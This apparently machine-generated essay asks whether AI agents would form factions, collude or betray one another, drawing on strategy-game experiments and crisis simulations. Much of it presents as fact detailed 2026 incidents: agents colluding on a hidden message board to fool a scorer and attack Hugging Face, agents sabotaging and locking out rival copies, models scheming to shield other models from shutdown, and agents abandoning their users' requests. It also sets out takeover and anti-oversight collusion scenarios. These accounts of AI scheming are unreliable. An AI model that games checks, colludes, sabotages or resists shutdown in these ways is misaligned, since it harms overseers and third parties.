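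Agents that reason alike can cause harm together without any agreement. If each sees that demand was low last time and decides to make a request, their combined requests overload the system. Mori and Johnson's results may show this problem, which is neither an alliance nor collusion.

### A collective that nobody planned

Much stronger evidence of collusion comes from outside games. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a software system they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes a message board on which about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

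Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Their goal was to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked. This was collusion, unlike the alliances in Diplomacy or Agent Island, because nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, they aimed to cheat, and they harmed another company.

The agents quickly divided the work into projects, set rules for changing shared files and let one another veto risky steps. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The rules sometimes failed, and agents complained when others ignored a request to wait or changed their files. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

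Some agents also took risks for the group by running experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or that expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. These agents had little to lose, so they sacrificed less than it first appears. One agent proposed a kind of experiment but dropped its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit. Another promised to take part, tried to delay, and decided to go ahead after others pressed it to keep its word.

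In the incident, agents that expected to fail were often the easiest to recruit, and some reasoned that their peers would benefit even though they themselves would not. A Diplomacy player with no hope of winning, by contrast, may have no reason to help stop a leader.

The agents that helped one another in this incident had much in common. METR estimates that about 95 percent were instances of one internal OpenAI model and about 5 percent were instances of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on similar tasks and trying to fool the same scorer, and one agent's success did not prevent another's. The incident shows that similar agents can build a large collective without instructions, but it does not show that they would divide into rival factions or prefer their own lineage when agents of another lineage were available.

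Training may also have made cooperation more likely. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though METR did not examine whether this explained their behavior. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. These agents had already found the board and stayed on it, so the figure does not show how often a typical agent would join such a group.

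The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, and they found that it made mistakes and often adopted the agents' viewpoint. It may therefore have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators. The broad picture is more reliable than the details of what the agents intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written by one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they put much effort into fooling the scorer.

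### Later tests of contact between agents

OpenAI has since tested whether a newer model is less likely to seek out other agents. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about the presence of other agents and the chance of contacting them in 43 percent of a sample of runs on difficult security tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4 percent, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 percent.

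The fall from 43 to 4 percent is encouraging, but it is based on what the models wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra may therefore think about other agents more often than its written reasoning shows.

Another test measured behavior directly. An agent had a web-browsing task but no internet connection, and it could reach a simulated message board. The board contained messages that encouraged it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information or approving illicit access:

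| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

Both models found the board in at least 97.5 percent of runs, so the difference was not due to Astra overlooking the board. Because OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behavior, the rates do not predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

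The test is also only loosely related to factions. The messages were already on the board when the agent arrived, so the agent could not build trust with a partner or work toward a shared goal over several days. Refusing bad instructions from a stranger is different from refusing to help a familiar agent with the same problem. A closer test would let agents work together and vary whether their partners ran on the same model or a competitor's.

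OpenAI's measurements also leave out agents working for the same user in its coding tool, Codex, although the company saw such agents communicate during internal testing. These agents are more likely to share a model and a goal, as most of the agents in the July incident did.

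## How far the set-up produces the behavior

OpenAI designed its message-board test to provoke misconduct. Designers of strategy games also choose the prompt, the rules and the opponents, and those choices could produce much of the behavior that looks like loyalty, treachery or a failure to balance. One way to test this is to change one of those choices while keeping the model the same.

### Telling a model to attack

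Duffy and colleagues did this with the wording of their Diplomacy prompts. They thought small models wasted too many turns holding, so they wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts and tested them on Mistral-Small:

| Prompt | Main message | Share of orders that were holds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reach 18 centres | 58.9% |
| Light aggression | Support your own attacks first and your allies' moves second | 45.8% |
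| Risk-taking | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even failed attacks tie down defenders | 40.8% |
| Overtly offensive | Holding never wins, and every plan must name a centre to capture | 24.1% |

The original prompt, which Duffy and colleagues describe as minimal, already told agents to "Expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. The experiment therefore does not show how the model plays without a prompt urging it to attack.

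In other games, Devstral-Small played France and won three of ten with the original prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one. If the prompts were equally effective, a gap this large would appear only about 2 percent of the time. But the aggressive prompt also included more examples of support orders, and Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded more often with it. Some of the extra wins may therefore have come from better play rather than aggression.

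No effective coalition stopped France in those nine games. But if France's prompt was the only change, its rivals were just as able to unite in both sets of games, and France still won three times as often. The number of solo wins depends on how hard the leader pushes, so it is a poor measure of how willing the others are to balance.

The rivals may also have been too passive to stop anyone. Suppose France has 12 units and the others have 22. If the rivals hold 58.9 percent of the time and France holds 24.1 percent, each side has about nine units moving or supporting in a given turn. The rivals have then lost their advantage in numbers without deciding to tolerate the leader. (Units that hold still defend their provinces, so this matters more for retaking ground than for keeping it.)

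Other features of the design limit what can be concluded from the result. The tested model always played France, which did much better than Russia in the games between copies of Cicero. The opponents were small models that might fail to unite against any player. Games stopped in 1925, and a cautious France that would have won in 1930 did not count as a winner, so the aggressive prompt may have made some wins faster rather than more likely.

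### Moves that nobody chose

Some behavior comes from how the software handles mistakes. In the Duffy harness, a unit holds if the model repeatedly fails to give it a valid order. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same Diplomacy engine but allowed ten retries for illegal moves, after which the model lost the game. A model that makes many mistakes would forfeit in *SPIN-Bench*, but in the Duffy harness it would look passive, and an observer who saw only the holds might think it was passing the buck.

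*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which corrected its own first release against the raw records, warns of an additional risk with reasoning models: their hidden reasoning can use up their text allowance without anyone noticing. Because the software may then supply a move in the model's place, researchers should record which moves the model chose and which the software supplied.

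The information in the prompt also affects how agents play. Duffy and colleagues noticed that past orders influenced models' new ones, and that models gave more successful orders when the prompt left out this history. A long peace between two agents could therefore come partly from repeating past orders, which an observer might mistake for loyalty.

Negotiation can also impair a model's reasoning. Yao and colleagues report that large-scale social interaction made strong planners such as OpenAI's o1 reason less coherently. This may also explain why o3's lead was larger in no-press games, where players cannot negotiate. Duffy and colleagues attributed the larger lead to o3's reluctance to attack friends.

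### The same crisis in another language

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether a prompt's language changes a model's advice. Two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10 each round. Level 10 is a nuclear launch, which only Alpha can order. It destroys Beta and wins the game at once.

Touchent scripted the first nine rounds and asked the model to advise Alpha in the last one. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Nine models each faced three scenarios in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs of every combination. These are the launch rates for five of the models:

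| Model | Alpha losing: English / Japanese | Tied: English / Japanese | Alpha winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

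The other four models launched in at least 68 percent of runs in every language and scenario.

Language affected Sonnet least when Alpha was losing and could win only by launching. In that case, Sonnet launched at least 90 percent of the time in all four languages. When Alpha was winning, launching gained nothing, because Beta could not go above level 8 and Alpha could secure victory by matching it. This suggests wording has more influence when the incentives are weak. Opus is an exception, since Japanese halved its launch rate even when it could win only by launching.

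Switching from English to another language sometimes made models more likely to launch. When Alpha was winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run. That increase is larger than the fall in Japanese. When the two sides were tied, Opus never launched in English but launched in 30 percent of Portuguese runs.

Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Sonnet advised a winning Alpha again, this time with an explicit instruction to write its analysis in one of the two languages:

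| Language of the prompt | Launches when reasoning in English | Launches when reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Touchent concludes that the language of the reasoning drives the effect. It clearly matters more than the language of the prompt, and a poor translation cannot explain the fall in launches from 93 to 37 percent, since both groups received the same English prompt. But the prompt's language probably matters too. Among runs with Japanese reasoning, launches fell from 11 in 30 with the English prompt to 2 in 30 with the translated one, which is unlikely to be chance.

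Sonnet launched in 40 percent of the original English runs. Telling it to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already, raised the rate to 93 percent. The instruction had nothing to do with war or winning, but it changed the advice almost as much as switching the reasoning to Japanese did.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries associations with their victims. Sonnet did use moral language more often in Japanese, and in English it recommended launching in 1 of the 13 answers that contained such language and 11 of the 17 that did not. But Sonnet's launches also fell to zero in French when Alpha was winning, so Japan's history cannot be the whole explanation.

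### Asking again in different words

A difference in answers between two prompts means little unless we know how much the answers vary under one prompt. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise an American president during a crisis over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

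The researchers collected 20 answers at a time and used software to score how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In their tests, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a difference in meaning. By this standard, all five models gave inconsistent advice even when the prompt stayed the same.

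They also wrote 20 equivalent versions of the prompt and turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's answers. The answers still differed in meaning, but less than repeated answers to a single prompt did with ordinary sampling. An experimenter who runs each wording once could therefore mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

The score does not measure aggression, however. Two GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73 as a pair proposed different plans, but neither was clearly more warlike. The first proposed talks through the United Nations, the withdrawal of a damaged destroyer and continued military aid. The second proposed a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline and automated defenses for the fleet.

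The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues measures changes in aggression more directly and uses newer models. They added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Nuclear threats or use then became more common in the answers of DeepSeek (by 8.3 percentage points), GPT-5.2 (4.2) and GLM-4.7 (4.1). The other five models showed no significant change. Alarming wording can therefore make some models more aggressive, but the effects are much smaller than those Touchent found.

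### Objectives and training texts

League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives help produce the agents' behavior, because the agents in their border dispute used nuclear weapons only after one state, Red, received an explicit goal. The researchers had earlier given Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which did not make the crisis worse. The agents had staged nuclear demonstrations in the original version, but with the new weapons they found a way to end the crisis without any.

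The version with new weapons is hard to explain on the structural reading, since a stronger Red should have alarmed its rival, Blue, but each version had only a few runs. Rivera and colleagues' experiment also suggests that agents can escalate without an explicit goal of winning. Their agents had no victory condition, although they chose from a menu of actions and some represented nations that wanted to change the world order.

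In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the behavior to the texts that models learn from. They say governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats without the doubts. Touchent's results are compatible with this explanation, since reasoning in another language may draw on different texts.

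To distinguish between these explanations, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario. Some agents would receive a goal and others would choose their own. Within each group, some would pick moves from a menu and others would write their own. If agents escalated only when given a goal, training texts alone could not be the cause. But the texts might still affect how violently a model pursues its goal, so both explanations could be partly right.

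Free-form moves also create a problem, because someone has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model is the referee, model-written text determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. A war could begin because the referee interpreted an ambiguous patrol as an attack.

### Paying players to disarm

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the payoffs instead. Each winter, players earn one point for every supply centre they control beyond their number of units. The game lasts a fixed number of years, and nobody wins by reaching 18 centres. A player with five centres earns 3 points that year if they have two units, but none if they have five.

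Suppose a player has four centres and six years left. If it keeps its centres, it earns 24 points with no units or 12 with two. Suppose also that two units would prevent an attack, and that a player with none would immediately lose everything if attacked. Disarming then has the higher expected score when the chance of attack is below one-half. In standard Diplomacy, disarming earns nothing.

The agents took far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. The models were early ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and most comparisons used only five games of each kind. The instructions changed along with the rules, so wording could explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that attacks in standard Diplomacy depend heavily on its scoring and are not good evidence that models generally favour conquest.

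The new payoffs explain only part of the agents' behavior. The exploiter described earlier behaved peacefully until three years had passed or the others had only ten units left. It then seized centers and disarmed again near the end to collect points. A single exploiter was able to profit this way. Trusting it at first could have been reasonable, but once it attacked, its neighbors had good reason to rearm. Their failure to do so looks like a weakness of the models rather than a response to the scoring.

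### Famous games and suspected tests

Models may also act on what they have read about a game. Duffy and colleagues' prompt names Diplomacy, so an agent does not have to recognize it. A model could have learned that Diplomacy players are supposed to betray their allies, and that expectation could affect how it plays, even though Duffy and colleagues describe the game as resistant to memorization because it is so open-ended.

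Prior knowledge probably shaped play in a set of Napoleonic wargames described by League and Dawson, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that their models knew a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma when they used one of the models to help write their code. To test how much such knowledge matters in Diplomacy, an experimenter could rename the game, the countries and the provinces while keeping the map and rules. If agents then broke fewer promises, Diplomacy's reputation would be part of the explanation.

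An agent may also act differently because it thinks nothing real is at stake. When Touchent asked directly about using nuclear weapons, several models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine models took part when the prompt described the decision as a move in an academic simulation. The two requests differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a fictional setting can lead a model to make choices it would otherwise avoid.

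Little direct evidence exists on how often agents in strategy games suspect that they are being tested. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark that does not use games, searched the text from 1,680 runs for phrases such as "being tested". Most matches concerned the task itself. The clear cases came mainly from Gemini Pro and usually accompanied a refusal or safe behavior. This search would miss suspicion that a model did not write down or that appeared only in encrypted reasoning.

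### What the set-up does not explain

Models often behave differently under identical prompts, so the set-up cannot fully explain their behavior. When Alpha was winning, Opus launched in none of Touchent's 120 runs across four languages, while GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in each language. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers. Duffy and colleagues found that Qwen3's messages became more aggressive during a game while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed mild, although both played France against the same opponents.

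These differences between models may not extend to other kinds of decision. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. Payne, however, sees striking parallels between the models' styles in his simulated nuclear crises and those in the earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

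Some effects also hold across models. All four of Chupilkin's models went to war in every game with a known final period, as the incentives would predict. Seven of the eight models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark recommended nuclear options most often to North Korea, but that pattern more likely comes from text about that country in their training data than from incentives.

### Controls for a balancing experiment

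An experiment that aims to show whether agents balance against a leader should include these controls:

- Neutral wording. The prompt should explain the rules and the value of a draw without recommending attack, defense or loyalty. Researchers should repeat the experiment with several paraphrases, and hide model names, since even false labels can create factions.
- Rotated seats. Each model should play all seven countries. Duffy and colleagues spent between $15 and $250 to test a model in 20 games as France, so 20 games in every seat would cost roughly $105 to $1,750 at the same prices.
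- Equal opponents. The other players should be about as capable as the leader and come from several model families, so that one weak or trusting model does not decide the result.
- A visible leader. Every agent should see the number of centres each player holds, and researchers should define the leader in advance.
- A chance baseline. Researchers should report the balancing score described earlier, along with a separate count of idle units within reach of the leader.
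- A human comparison. People should play from the same positions, with the same scoring and limits on messages.

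## What the games say about future AI factions

Even an experiment with all these controls would show only how agents behave in a game. Its results would help predict how future AI systems with conflicting goals treat one another only if those systems had similar tendencies to today's models and faced similar incentives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, warns that it is hard to build test environments realistic enough for the lessons to transfer. The games differ from a real contest in some ways that exaggerate violence and in others that understate it.

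### Conflict without an instruction to win

Agents in Diplomacy are prompted to win, but a real AI system might want something narrower, such as finishing a job for its user, and might not mind if a rival does well. For this reason, betrayal is probably more common in the games than it would be among real systems. Balancing may be too, since an agent that doesn't care who comes out ahead has no reason to stop a leader that leaves it alone.

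But agents can also fight when nobody has told them to win. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine. Each copy had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

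With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rivals' processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent first locked the others out and then restored their access.

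The prompts made the three goals incompatible but did not ask for sabotage or describe a contest, so the experiment is better evidence than Diplomacy that capable agents may fight over a shared resource. It is not better evidence of balancing, because Anthropic sorted the runs only by whether they ended in force, surrender, truce or stalemate, and those categories do not show whether two agents ever allied against the strongest.

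### Higher stakes and no final turn

Losing a game has no lasting effect on a model, which can play again a minute later. An AI system defeated in a real conflict might lose its computers or its chance to pursue its goals. Higher stakes give weak players more reason both to stop a leader and to avoid provoking one.

In the earlier example of a leader with 12 centres, a player that fights alongside two others can expect about 0.10, and one that stays out gets nothing if the leader wins. Suppose the leader instead spares players that submit, leaving each of them 0.05, and destroys those that fight and lose. If at most two others will fight, a player should then join them only if it thinks the chance that both will fight is above 52 percent, whereas before any chance was enough. A real leader that can punish and reward its rivals could therefore face less balancing than the games suggest.

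Real rivals also have no agreed final turn. All of Chupilkin's games with a known last period ended in war, so games with deadlines probably exaggerate how often AI systems would attack one another. But an AI might still foresee a deadline of its own. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one. If people were about to build a superintelligence that served them, AIs with other goals would be about to lose their last chance at the universe's resources, and might behave very differently from how they had for years.

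### Hidden strength and easy copies

When a faction's power is hidden, others are less likely to balance against it, or at least slower to do so. In Diplomacy, every player can count the leader's supply centres. An AI system's power is harder to measure exactly, and the system or its owner may have reasons to hide it. In Agent Island, the strongest player often survived the votes, perhaps because the others did not know how strong it was.

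Power can also grow faster outside the game, because software can run as many copies of itself as its computers allow. Suppose a leader starts with 12 units of computing power against its rivals' combined 22, and doubles its power every month while they double theirs every two months. After one month it has 24 to their 31, and after two it has 48 to their 44. A coalition that could have stopped the leader at the start is now weaker than it. But if the rivals can grow just as quickly, each needs allies less, and internal balancing becomes more attractive.

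Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game together, 18 of them chose an identical name for their branch of the code. This matters for a coalition. Suppose a leader has six rivals and any three can stop it:

| Chance that each rival decides to fight | Leader stopped if the rivals decide independently | Leader stopped if they all decide alike |
|---|---|---|
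| 30% | 26% | 30% |
| 50% | 66% | 50% |
| 70% | 93% | 70% |

Independent rivals can make up for one another's mistakes, but identical rivals either all fight the leader or all stay out of the fight. A world that runs mostly on one or two models would therefore stop a leader less reliably than a game among seven different models, unless most rivals were unlikely to fight anyway.

Similarity might also help through a line of reasoning that Hammond and colleagues discuss, in which an agent facing a near-copy treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. In the 12-centre example, each rival is tempted to stay home while three others fight. If all six rivals always choose alike, that outcome is impossible. Either they all fight and expect about 0.10 each, or they all stay home and get nothing, so none of them gains by passing the buck.

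Current models do not reliably reason this way. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk, Anthropic found that they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left everyone with a lower score than if they had all cooperated.

### Promises that bind

Most of the games let players break any agreement. AI systems might eventually be able to read one another's code, or run a copy of a rival to see what it would do. In theory, this could build trust, but Hammond and colleagues report that it has no practical applications yet.

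Binding promises would reduce betrayal, but their effect on balancing is harder to predict. They would hold a coalition together, because no member could desert. They would also let the leading faction promise not to expand, which would remove the reason to fight it. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that German fear of a rising Russia helped cause the First World War, and that a credible Russian promise of restraint might have prevented it. Binding commitments would also make threats more believable, so a strong AI could use them for extortion.

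*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, a post on the Alignment Forum, takes this idea furthest. It describes superintelligent AIs whose goals conflict with humans' and with one another's. They could build a joint successor that gives some weight to each AI's goals, then hand it all their resources. If two equal AIs fought and the war destroyed a fifth of what they were fighting over, each could expect 40 percent of the original total, compared with 50 percent from a fair merger.

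Diplomacy has no such option, so its alliances may break down where real ones would hold. But the plan requires AIs to specify their own goals exactly and check that the successor has them. The post concedes that an AI could try to sabotage the successor in its own favor.

Agents have already improvised a weaker kind of commitment. In several of the shared-machine runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest and let the winner choose the language. The agent that had been assigned Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favor Rust. It won, and the losers kept the agreement without any enforcement, even though this meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

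### A human side

People take part in some of the games, but only as ordinary players. In a real conflict between AI systems, people might own the computers, shut systems down or offer rewards. A weak AI could ask people for protection instead of forming a coalition, which would make balancing among AIs less necessary. Or the AIs could treat human control as a shared problem and put aside their disputes. The games cannot show which is more likely, because none of them offers agents either choice.

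AI factions may also include people from the start. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems that faithfully serve their owners can still come into conflict if the owners' interests differ. The games model this case more realistically than they model a contest between AIs with goals of their own, because a government or company would give its agent a goal, much as an experimenter does. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) rely on this kind of comparison in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, citing the escalation in Rivera and colleagues' simulations as a reason for researchers to work on arms control for military AI.

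### Reasons to expect similar behavior

Companies deploy many of the models in these experiments as agents, often with little change beyond a new prompt and new tools. The chat models that broke promises in Diplomacy had no special training for the game, so their ability and willingness to break promises came from their general training. These tendencies will very likely appear in at least some real negotiations.

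Price-fixing is one of the few behaviors that can be compared between an experiment and a real market. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar result among German gas stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28 percent in local markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than language models, so the comparison is better evidence of an incentive to collude than of any particular model's tendency to do so.

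Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models, each working alone, took harmful actions against real systems after receiving prompts that described a simulation. A model may therefore act in the world much as it would in an exercise, so it would be a mistake to dismiss everything agents do in games as play.

### Reasons to doubt it

A model that lies in Diplomacy may only be playing the role it thinks the game calls for. A worrying AI faction would have goals that nobody had assigned it. If a model breaks a promise in order to reach 18 centres, we learn how it pursues an assigned goal, but not whether it would develop a rival goal and keep it across many tasks.

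Anthropic (2026) looked more directly for goals that models had not been assigned. It ran simulations with models from six companies and studied cases in which a model pursued motives of its own. The researchers were searching for such failures under controlled conditions, so their findings do not show how common these motives are or whether different AIs would share them.

Results also change quickly from one model to the next. A researcher would have predicted endless sabotage after testing only Opus 4.6 on the shared machine, but peace after testing only Mythos 5. Greater capability does not seem to simply make agents more peaceful, however, since Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making a truce.

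Training can account for some of these changes. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. Behavior that depends on a recent training decision is a poor basis for predicting how future systems will act.

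This objection is weaker against the structural reading. A finding that held for all four of Chupilkin's models, such as the effect of knowing when the game will end, is more likely to hold for future systems than any one model's rate of betrayal. The finding would still fail if future systems could do things the game ruled out, such as make binding promises.

### Would AIs check a leading AI?

The science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) argues that people should set AIs to police one another, because only rivalry among the powerful has ever kept them accountable. He does not expect this to happen by itself. The top AIs would have to be separate individuals, and people would have to reward them, perhaps with memory and processing power, for exposing one another's faults.

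In a later essay, *Contemplating artificial intelligence*, Brin (2026) suggests that ruling AIs might come to want such a system themselves. Seeing no sign of other civilizations in the cosmos, they might conclude that concentrated power leads to stagnation, which would give them a reason to keep many kinds of AI that could hold one another to account. A leader would then have a motive to limit its own power, whereas in Waltz's argument rivals limit it out of fear.

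*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts some kind of balance. It argues from game theory and evolutionary biology that agents with power over one another tend to settle into stable arrangements, such as cooperating or avoiding each other. But the argument assumes that each side remains powerful, and the post does not explain what would stop one AI from outgrowing the others, as the leader did in the doubling example.

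None of these arguments is based on games between language models, and the games give them little support. Models recommend balancing when researchers ask for advice, but nobody has shown that they reliably act against a leader when doing so hurts their own position. The real incidents offer little support either. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group that attacked Hugging Face. But the agents that found the group's message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they are a poor guide to how AIs in general would police one another.

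### Would they betray one another?

The evidence here is stronger. Several general-purpose models have broken promises when they had something to gain, including promises they had privately planned to break. Agents also deceived and sabotaged copies of themselves outside a board game, in the fights over the shared machine. It is reasonable to expect some future AI systems to do the same if their goals clash and nobody can enforce an agreement.

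AIs might still be able to work together. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product, and 90 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all three agree to charge 15, each sells to 30 customers and earns 150 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 takes every customer and earns 360 that round, but if the others respond with a price war, it earns almost nothing afterwards. It would have earned 450 by keeping the agreement for three rounds. Agents can keep a deal for purely selfish reasons, as long as they expect to meet again and can see who has broken it.

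Whether agents fight or conspire also depends on whether they can all succeed. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could all succeed, but those on the shared machine could not, because the program had to end up in one language. Anderson warns against concluding from the recent incidents that collusion is the only danger, and expects competitive training to produce more conflict and exploitation.

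### Could humans rely on either?

Many plans for controlling advanced AI assume that AIs will not cooperate against people. Hammond and colleagues note that several AI safety methods, including some in which one system oversees another, could fail if the systems learned to collude. Rivalry among AIs helps people only if the AIs fight over things that do not harm people and side with people when it matters, and AIs could betray one another constantly without doing either.

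The post on allied AIs argues that AIs would side with each other even if they were enemies, because they could negotiate faster and more often with one another than with people. It compares humanity to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other, but they meet constantly, discover the scheme and make each other better offers. The argument is plausible if people can neither control how AIs communicate nor match what AIs offer one another. But negotiating quickly does not make a partner trustworthy, and models in the games broke many agreements despite having plenty of chances to talk.

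A reply in the LessWrong discussion *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* predicts two blocs instead. AIs that partly share human goals would gather around humanity, and the others might form a coalition against them. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents formed groups around something as trivial as a color, so a shared reference point can be enough. Their results don't suggest that agents would choose human interests as that point.

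People could also make a credible promise to reward AIs that side with humans when they could have helped other AIs seize power, as *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes. Suppose an AI would get 10 percent of the world's resources from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. People offer it 5 percent if it refuses to take part, and it is 80 percent sure that they will keep their promise. The offer has an expected value of 4 percent, so the AI should accept if the takeover has less than a 40 percent chance of success. If the AI is only 50 percent sure, the limit falls to 25 percent.

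The plan is also weakest here, because the AIs have less reason to accept the offer as they grow stronger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the situation to children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay them from a treasure chest to inform on one another, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

Recent experiments give some support to this worry. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers found models working out how to save other models from shutdown, in notes the researchers had told them were unmonitored. Anderson adds that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be independent. A person relying on one AI to report another needs it to do so nearly every time, and the evidence already includes several failures, though these cases do not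 show that AIs have a lasting loyalty to one another.
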